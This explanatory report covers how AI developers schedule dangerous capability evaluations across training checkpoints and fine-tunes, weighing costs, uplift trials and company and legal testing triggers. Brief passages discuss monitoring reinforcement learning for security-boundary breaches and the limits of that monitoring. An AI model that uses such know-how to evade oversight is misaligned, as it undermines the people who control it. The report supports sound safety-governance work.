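# Scheduling Dangerous Capability Evaluations Across Many Model Checkpoints

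## What is being scheduled, and why can't every version be fully tested?

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack. The companies that build the most capable models run these evaluations during training and before release, partly under their own policies and partly because some laws now require it. Scheduling them means deciding which versions of a model to test, how often to test them, which tests to run first, and when to stop. Developers need a schedule because they can save a new version of a model with almost no effort, while the most informative tests take skilled people weeks or months.

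### Checkpoints, fine-tunes and thresholds

Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, over weeks or months. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers turn the result into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Engineers save the weights at intervals during training. Each saved copy, called a *checkpoint*, is a complete working model that can be tested. EleutherAI, a research group, published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia series, 2,464 in all, so that others could study how training unfolds. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of testing costs, cites this case and a warning from Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than pretraining.

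A *fine-tune* is an existing model that has been trained further, usually for a narrower purpose such as coding or customer service. Some fine-tunes exist only for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September 2026, describes a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards. Testers want such a variant because a refusal to answer a question about pathogens doesn't show whether the model can answer it. Here, *version* means any checkpoint or fine-tune that someone could test separately. The number of versions can differ from the number of product names. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so they count as one version in a test of underlying capability.

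The evaluations test whether a version has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous capability at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches one threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A *crossing* is the point at which a version first meets a threshold, and the *margin* is the distance between a version's measured capability and the threshold. The margin is hard to measure because companies describe thresholds in words, while tests produce scores. When it announced the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its preset levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that some models had clearly come near a threshold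 but no one could tell whether they had passed it.

OpenAI deals with the gap by testing in two stages. It first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Experts, laboratories and outside organisations then check the findings through more expensive work. Most developers follow the same broad pattern. This report uses *screening test* for a cheap and usually automated test used to decide whether a more expensive one is needed, and *full assessment* for the complete set of tests, including expert and outside work, on which the company bases its judgment. Both depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools and extra training, because too little of it makes a capable model look weak.

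### What the tests cost

Automated question sets are the quickest kind of evidence to collect. A computer asks the model a few hundred questions and marks the answers, which takes minutes or hours. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, asks about practical virology problems, some with images. Such a test measures knowledge, which no longer distinguishes one model from another. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high.

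Agent tasks come closer to real work. The model acts over many steps, running programs, searching the web and correcting its own mistakes, and the tester scores what it produces. In one Anthropic task, the model tries to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. The best public cost figures come from general benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), which measure ordinary ability but use the same kind of testing setup. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, making 21,730 attempts in total. Run one after another, the tasks in a single benchmark could take weeks; spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines cut this to hours. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 runs, most of them from the same project, at about $46,000, or roughly $190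 a run. The cost per run varies enormously, as these figures from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* show.

| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 scientific data tasks | $0.19–$77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and other tools | $7.80–$2,829 |
| RE-Bench | 7 AI research engineering problems, up to 8 hours each | $140–$840 (processors only) |
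| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 AI research papers | about $9,500 |

These prices cover a single run, which is often not enough. On a customer-service benchmark mentioned in the same survey, performance could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. For a dangerous task, the worry is instead that a single run can understate the risk, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Eight runs would raise the cost of the $40,000 leaderboard to about $320,000 and the cost of one model's PaperBench result to more than $75,000. Developers also test repeatedly as they build. *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes a way to cut these costs, notes that a development cycle can involve dozens of benchmark runs, and that a single pass over one software benchmark costs more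 than $2,200 for the most expensive model it lists.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate it, costs more and is harder to repeat. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used panels of internal and outside experts. It also paired five PhD-level biologists with people skilled in using language models, gave them 16 hours to devise defences against engineered pathogens, and had independent specialists grade the plans. Small panels produce noisy evidence. For example, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as equal to its predecessor's and comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it a score of 0.

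The exercise for the next model, Mythos 5.2, was larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of two scenarios, each with 16 participants and a 16-hour limit. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. Question sets don't produce this kind of estimate. If all 32 people worked the full time, the exercise took 512 hours. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, their time would cost about $77,000, excluding the cost of designing the scenarios and grading the reports.

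Outside testing adds calendar time. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early checkpoint and dated its observations 23 September, 47 days before the model's release on 9 November. Anthropic's human testers had also mostly used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos 5.1. Even for a flagship model, some of the evidence that takes the most effort to collect comes from an earlier version than the one customers receive.

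### The slow extreme: a laboratory trial

A human uplift trial directly tests whether people get further with the model than without it, which is what the threshold is about. Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without AI and compare the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial yet in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants had the internet, and about half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. They worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth,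 assemble two pieces of DNA correctly and produce a harmless virus.

Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore some evidence against a very large effect, but there may have been a modest effect or none.

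A slow, careful and expensive trial can still miss the effect it was designed to detect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few participants succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants spent about 22,600 hours on the trial in total. They were paid by the hour, and at an assumed $20 an hour their pay would come to about $450,000, excluding staff, materials and the laboratory. The delay is a more serious problem than the cost. The sessions ran from June to August 2025, and the paper is dated February 2026. Two new models were added during the trial, one of them four days before it ended. The results describe the models of mid-2025, and Anthropic has since released several generations of stronger ones. Anthropic has made the same complaint about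 laboratory studies in general, saying that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. It now says that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

Computer-based trials are cheaper and faster, but a company that ran only those would not know what happens at the bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer and found that access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Some of the gap between the two trials may come from their different models and participants. But Hong and colleagues also saw people struggle with things that no computer test includes, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

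### Why falling prices do not solve the problem

The price of running AI models is dropping fast, so a schedule might soon seem unnecessary. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 a question; less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. For 200 such questions, the cost fell from about $60 to 8 cents.

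Their figure follows the *cheapest* model that can reach a fixed score. A safety tester has to run the checkpoint that may be dangerous, and new frontier models are seldom cheap. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline in an index covering 3,208 models, with prices falling by about half each year after adjusting for quality. Zhu also finds that the buyer's price per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length use more text for each task. The tests must also get harder as the models improve. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a quick set of 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, the model did too well for the tasks to provide one, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks.

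Expert time does not become cheaper when computing does. Trials of whether a model helps novices still need novices, and cell cultures in the laboratory grow no faster. Experts are especially scarce for Anthropic's more advanced biological threshold, which depends on whether a model can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, because few other people can judge that. Suppose a full assessment costs $200,000, with $150,000 for people and laboratories and $50,000 for computing. If the price of computing falls 13-fold in a year, the total drops to about $154,000, and further falls cannot bring it below $150,000.

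### Misses and delays

A testing schedule can let a dangerous version through in two ways. One is a *miss*, a test result that wrongly puts a version below the threshold. The *sensitivity* of a test is the chance that it detects a crossing, so a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 misses one crossing in ten. The other is a long *detection delay*, the time between a crossing and its discovery, which can happen even if every result is correct. If a company runs only one accurate test, at the end of a six-month training run, it will discover a crossing from the third week about five months late. In the meantime, its staff may have been using the model under security designed for a weaker one.

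More sensitive tests and more frequent tests have to be funded from the same budget. Sensitive tests tend to cost more, so a company that buys them can test less often, and its delays grow. Frequent cheap tests shorten the delays but may miss more, and they produce more *false alarms*, results that wrongly suggest that a version has crossed. A false alarm doesn't directly endanger anyone, but it takes up the time of experts who could have been examining another version.

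An example shows how large these trade-offs can be, using invented numbers of the same order as the prices above. A lab trains one model for 26 weeks, saves a checkpoint each week and makes 60 fine-tunes, for a total of 86 versions. A screening test costs $5,000 and a full assessment $200,000. Each has a sensitivity of 0.9. The screening test gives a false alarm for 10% of the versions that have not crossed; the full assessment, for simplicity, gives none. Crossings occur at random at a constant average rate of one a year. The expected number in 26 weeks is therefore 0.5, and the probability of at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 39%.

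Giving every version a full assessment would cost $17.2 million, while screening every version would cost $430,000. Staff and time might be tighter limits than money. If each assessment took the ten business days that METR had with Mythos 5.1, the lab would need six or seven teams working continuously for all 26 weeks. A laboratory trial on the scale of the one by Hong and colleagues, which took nearly eight months from first session to published paper, would outlast the training run.

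Between those extremes, the lab has three choices to make. It has to decide which tests to run first on a given version, and whether a cheap test is enough. It also has to decide which versions to prioritize. A $2 million budget for full assessments covers ten of the 86, and the candidates include the final checkpoint, a fine-tune trained on biology papers and a variant without safeguards. Finally, it has to decide how often to test during training.

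Changing one of these changes the cost of the others. Screening the 26 checkpoints every week costs $130,000. Screening every fourth week, six times in all, costs $30,000 but can leave a crossing unexamined for up to four weeks. If no crossing occurs, weekly screening will produce 2.6 false alarms on average and four-weekly screening 0.6. If the lab follows up each alarm with a full assessment, the extra false alarms from weekly screening add an average of $400,000 to the $100,000 difference in screening costs.

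## When do company policies and laws require testing?

Company policies and laws already set part of a lab's testing schedule, using four kinds of trigger. They can require a test when a model has been trained with a set amount more compute than the last one tested, when a set time has passed, when staff judge that a model has become much more capable, or when the company is about to release it. The trigger largely determines which versions are tested. A compute trigger can require a test of a checkpoint in the middle of a training run, but it misses a fine-tune that used little compute. A release trigger covers the fine-tune that customers will get, but none of the checkpoints before it. Between 2023 and 2026, the largest developers moved from fixed compute and time triggers towards judgment and release triggers.

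### Counting compute

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect in September 2023. It required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, even during training, and another every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On its own it is a poor guide to capability, because better training methods can reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defines a *K*-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance equal to what the baseline model would gain from *K* times as much training compute. If *P*(*C*) is the performance that the baseline's training method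 reaches with compute *C*, and the baseline model used compute *C*<sub>0</sub>, then a new model that performs at *P*(*K* × *C*<sub>0</sub>) has *K* times the baseline's effective compute. A lab therefore reaches the fourfold trigger if it doubles its training compute and also improves its methods so that they need half as much compute for the same performance.

To estimate *K*, researchers can train smaller models by the same method, fit a curve of performance against compute, and find where the new model falls on it. Anthropic planned to do this with a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but it called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric. A weighted average could change very little after a sudden gain in one dangerous skill.

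The definition covers pretrained models, but much of a model's usefulness comes from later training, better prompts and better tools. Anthropic had no way to convert those gains into effective compute, so it used elapsed time to decide when to test for them.

A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustrative rate of progress of threefold in compute and threefold in algorithms per year, or ninefold combined. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months, so a time limit of either three or six months would require testing first. If progress doubled in speed, which in the footnote's terms means an 81-fold rise in a year, a fourfold rise would take just under four months and would trigger testing before a six-month limit did.

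Other companies chose different multiples. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised evaluations at every twofold increase during training runs (quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The number and timing of tests within a single run depend heavily on the multiple a company uses. Suppose that a 26-week run ends with nine times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, that effective compute builds up steadily, and that all three companies count from that earlier model. Tests would then be due after about 6, 12 and 23 weeks under the twofold rule, after about 12 weeks under the fourfold rule, and after about 17 weeks under the sixfold rule. Under the fourfold rule, the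 lab could train for the remaining 14 weeks without reaching another compute trigger, though the three-month calendar rule would still apply.

### Why Anthropic lengthened the interval

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the fourfold trigger but extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. It also disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and said the extra time had allowed its teams to improve their elicitation.

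This argument has some merit, because Anthropic admitted in the same disclosure that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, an evaluation is more likely to miss a capability. But the evidence comes from the company that wanted the change, and a three-day overrun doesn't show that the right interval is twice as long. Anthropic published no estimate of how much more sensitive the evaluations would be with the extra three months, or of how much further a model might advance in that time.

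The new version also separated a less demanding preliminary assessment from the full one. Anthropic would first run the preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. A model met this standard if it showed a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests in risky areas, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary. Ideally, the company would finish a full assessment and reach a decision within about a month. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

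If a model was only just below a threshold, a footnote in version 2.2 let the officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until stronger safeguards were ready. The policy also required informal forecasts of how much training and elicitation might raise test results before the next round of tests. Both measures are sensible, but the first was optional, and the policy gave no formula for either.

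Version 2.0 also dropped the 2023 policy's fixed safety buffer, a less conspicuous change that may have mattered more than the move to six months. Under the 2023 policy, evaluations were supposed to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute short of a threshold. A model that had just passed such a test would still be below the threshold after a fourfold increase in effective compute, when its next test was due. Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the buffer's size confidently, and conceded that its evaluations in one domain had never been explicitly designed to establish it. These are fair reasons not to rely on the sixfold figure, but dropping the buffer left the fourfold interval without a stated safety margin.

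SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, called the 2024 update a step backwards. It mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced precise commitments, which outsiders could check, with looser descriptions. Anthropic answered that tests chosen in advance go out of date and can miss new risks. The loss was limited on timing, because "six months" and "fourfold" could still be checked, at least by someone inside the company.

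### From test dates to Risk Reports

Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the fourfold trigger and the six-month testing rule. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, instead requires a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The report must present the evidence about each model it covers, including capability evaluations. It must also describe the safeguards and explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gave the same interval.

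The reports cover every publicly deployed model. They also cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either from automating research or from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. They automatically cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report describes the situation as of a *coverage date* up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July so that staff would not have to rush very recent changes into a long document.

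Anthropic must analyse a single model between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks of the two kinds just described, in which case it has 30 days to publish the analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes this determination, and the rule sets no deadline for making it. For example, if a model goes into internal use on day 1 and staff reach their conclusion on day 40, the analysis is due on day 70.

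A model that Anthropic does not consider significantly more capable can wait longer to appear in a Risk Report. Suppose it is released the day after a report's coverage date, that report is published 30 days later, and the next one comes a full six months after that. The model would then first appear in a Risk Report about seven months after its release. Customers would have some test results much sooner, because Anthropic publishes a system card with each release.

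The policy also allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together, and Anthropic expects to do so "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". The policy doesn't define how similar the models must be. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives some idea of the practice. The chapter on misaligned models is more than 60 pages long, and about one of those pages covers "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2".

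These rules don't cover checkpoints that haven't been deployed. Anthropic may still test one, as it did with an early checkpoint of Mythos 5.1. Its 2023 policy required a test during training once effective compute had risen fourfold, but its current policy has no such requirement.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the rewrite that bear on timing. First, it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a future model has passed a threshold, so it prefers to require a convincing argument rather than a fixed list of tests. Second, it no longer wants to commit to strict safeguards regardless of what competitors do, because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The second reason supports flexibility about pausing much more strongly than flexibility about testing, because testing burdens a company far less than a pause and helps it decide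 whether to consider one.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had a different worry, which he shared with *Time* magazine when the new policy came out. He feared that without binary thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Regular Risk Reports reduce this problem only if each one compares the current models with those from a year or two ago, as well as with those in the previous report. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, none might count as "significantly" more capable than its predecessor.

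### OpenAI: which deployments count?

OpenAI dropped its twofold compute rule in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework. The trigger is now a new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards report does not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- any agent, including one used only inside the company, that substantially advances the frontier;
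- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or publishing its weights;
- an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) that turns out to be unexpectedly more capable.

A rule based on compute has no equivalent of the third example. The weights may be the same, but once customers can fine-tune the model, earlier tests may no longer reflect what a determined user could get it to do.

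Before deployment, every covered model goes through OpenAI's automated tests, and its Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model needs the more resource-intensive ones. The rule for models still in training is much less specific. If forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI "will select an appropriate checkpoint during development" to be covered by its framework. The framework gives no criteria for choosing the checkpoint, no minimum number of checkpoints and no interval between them. A single early checkpoint would satisfy the wording, although it would provide little evidence about the finished model.

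A footnote covers versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a tested model. (Quantizing means storing the weights with less precision so that the model takes less compute to run.) If OpenAI has determined that the original model does not cross a High threshold, the lower of its two danger levels, these versions ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. In practice, they inherit the original model's "below High" finding, although the footnote mentions only safety measures and does not explicitly exempt them from tests. Whether the original model's result is good evidence about these versions is a separate question.

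Forecasts by definition miss an "unexpectedly" large increase, so unless a company finds out by chance, it needs at least a quick test of each descendant to learn that the exception applies. The footnote also does not relax testing for descendants of models that *have* crossed a High threshold. This makes it less useful at the frontier, because OpenAI now believes that one of its models, Astra, may have reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity.

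OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company will decide every six months whether to update the report on the risks of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the European code. OpenAI can therefore meet the six-month deadline without a new full assessment. It also "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that the risk has changed.

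### Conditions on training itself

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI's main rules applied to deployment, except for the one covering the chosen checkpoint. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in response to a serious security incident and preliminary evidence about Astra. Its largest planned run was still on hold at publication. In reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. This stage can add dangerous skills months before release, and the model may run programs while it learns.

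OpenAI also began to monitor this stage continuously. It now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. On 7 August, when it decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within the next 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

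Such monitoring detects only what a model does, so a model that would be good at cyberattacks but never attempts one during training produces no alert. A capability evaluation would measure that ability. The case is still useful for thinking about schedules because the capability finding immediately changed the frequency of another check. After 7 August, Astra's use with tools had continuous oversight.

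The next step was to set a condition for starting or continuing training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is a *safety case*, an organised, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI says it has not yet reached this goal. The journalist Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague from outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff do not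 acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. A new discovery that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

This last rule ties a fresh review to new evidence, which rules based on a calendar or a compute multiple cannot do. It is less clear how well it covers dangerous capabilities. According to Bu, the case deals with alignment training, containment and monitoring. A team could meet all three requirements without measuring how much the latest checkpoint would help someone make a pathogen.

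OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's controls by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. When its own staff start using a model, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and at release it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. In August the company said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring training and deployment together. In late September it was still working on a framework to codify the new training practices.

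### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines capability thresholds, called *critical capability levels*, and uses "early warning evaluations" to check whether a model is approaching one. Each evaluation has an *alert threshold*, set low enough to give a warning if the model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

Suppose, for example, that a test score of 60% corresponds to the critical level, scores have been rising by at most 5 percentage points a month, and the company tests every three months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 60 − (5 × 3) = 45%. If the company tested monthly, the threshold could be as high as 55%. If scores instead rose by up to 10 points a month, a company testing every three months would have to lower the threshold to 30% or test more often.

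The second version of the framework, from February 2025, replaced the sixfold and three-month targets with a commitment to test the most powerful models regularly. It also allowed the company to test more often or move the alert threshold, as in the example, if the rate of progress suggested that its safety buffer was no longer adequate. The method is good, but Google DeepMind did not publish the rate of progress it assumed, the size of the buffer or a maximum interval between tests, so outsiders cannot check whether an alert threshold is low enough.

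Google has acted on an alert at least once. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. It responded by speeding up its work on safeguards and planning more frequent tests. The third version of the framework, in September 2025, extended Google's safety reviews beyond public releases to large-scale internal use.

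### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a very large scale. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Providers can voluntarily follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter contains the most detailed rules on test timing in any legal regime for AI.

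Companies that sign the code agree to carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the European market, and to repeat it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. This could happen, for example, because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do. They also agree to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout the model's life, including development. A company may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, the number or kind of users, the compute the model uses to answer, or the tools the model can use. It must describe and justify its choice in its safety framework.

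This requirement applies to checkpoints during training, and it comes closer than any other rule to requiring a reasoned schedule. But the company picks the trigger points, and the code sets no minimum frequency. OpenAI's published summary shows how much discretion that leaves. The code commits signatories to running the lighter evaluations, but OpenAI wrote that it "may" run them, and its summary lists only two trigger points, an updated release and a suspected change in risk.

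For their most capable models on the market, signatories must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions. OpenAI adopted the same exceptions, with a small difference in the first. In the code, the first exception applies only if the model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies, and the tools and access it has are all unchanged. OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities have not changed materially.

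The third exception is the code's version of inheritance, and it relies on a *safe reference model*, usually one that has already been through the full process with an acceptable result. Another model counts as "similarly safe or safer" with respect to a given risk if it meets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause that harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also not know of any difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

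For example, a customer-service fine-tune of a fully assessed model probably qualifies if it scores the same as its parent on a short virology test and has the same tools and filters. If the company gives it access to laboratory software, it probably fails the third condition even with identical scores. The code is stricter than OpenAI's footnote in one important way, since it requires a benchmark result for the second model. The benchmark is also its weak point, because where models already pass most of the quick tests, as in Anthropic's biology testing, near-maximum scores won't show whether two models differ in capability.

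The Commission's guidelines for providers, also from July 2025, count everything a company does to a model after the main pretraining run, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The 86 versions in the earlier example could therefore be a single model under European law. An outside company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few fine-tunes come near that threshold, and a small one on pathogen data would not, so compute is a poor way to identify the versions most likely to be dangerous.

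### California's disclosure rule

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The developer decides what counts as a substantial modification, and its framework must explain how.

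The law's only short interval is for reporting on internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Because the requirement covers "any" such assessment, it sets a schedule for reporting assessments but not for conducting them.

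SB 53 is therefore mainly a disclosure rule, but it gives voluntary promises some force because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. A company that promises to test every four weeks risks a penalty if it falls behind, whereas a promise to test "from time to time" carries almost no such risk. The law therefore gives companies a reason to publish good plans, which help their reputation, but also a reason to keep those plans vague, which limits their legal risk.

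Anthropic's chief executive goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, along with evaluators who work inside each company and have much the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. If they can see checkpoints as they appear, they could ask for a test when something looks wrong, without waiting for a release or a scheduled date.

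### The triggers side by side

| Rule | Trigger | What falls due | Checkpoints in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | Evaluation for dangerous capabilities | Covered |
| Anthropic's policy, 2024 to early 2026 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training gains | Full assessment | Covered once a trigger is met |
| Anthropic's policy since 2026 | Three to six months; a significantly more capable or riskier model in use | Risk Report; analysis of a single model | Only if deployed internally |
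| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Deployment with a plausible chance of crossing | Automated tests, then deeper ones if needed | A selected checkpoint, if forecasts justify it |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Six months; updated release; suspected change in risk | Decision on updating a report; optional light tests | No fixed rule |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | Safety documentation | Covered, with a focus on alignment and containment |
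| Google DeepMind's framework | Regular tests; more often if progress speeds up | Early warning evaluations | No fixed interval |
| EU Code of Practice | Market release; weakened safety case; company's own trigger points; six months | Full assessment; light tests; updated report | Light tests |
| California's SB 53 | Release or substantial modification; three months for internal use | Published or confidential summaries | Only through internal use |

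None of these rules derives its interval from the resources testing requires, the error rates of the tests or a measured speed of progress. Three months, six months, twofold, fourfold and sixfold are all round numbers with no published calculation behind them. Anthropic came closest to an argument based on resources when it said that quarterly testing was crowding out better testing, but it gave no figures for either. Its original policy was at least consistent, because the sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests. Google DeepMind has the best principle, because its alert thresholds depend on how far a model might advance before the next test, but it has not published the numbers.

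The current rules would leave the 26-week lab to decide most of its testing schedule, including how often to screen its checkpoints and which versions to assess in full. In Europe, it would have to complete one full assessment before release and some lighter tests along the way, at points it chose. In California, it would have to publish a summary when it released the model.

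## How much does a test of one version say about another?

A lab that can run only ten full assessments for 86 versions has to assume something about the other 76. The current rules already allow such assumptions. OpenAI's footnote lets many fine-tunes rely on the finding for their parent model, and the European code accepts a short benchmark as part of the evidence that one model is as safe as another. Whether this is reasonable depends on two correlations. Related versions tend to have similar capabilities, so a result for one is evidence about the others. But tests also tend to miss capabilities in related versions for the same reasons, so a string of negative results is weaker evidence than it would be if the tests' errors were independent.

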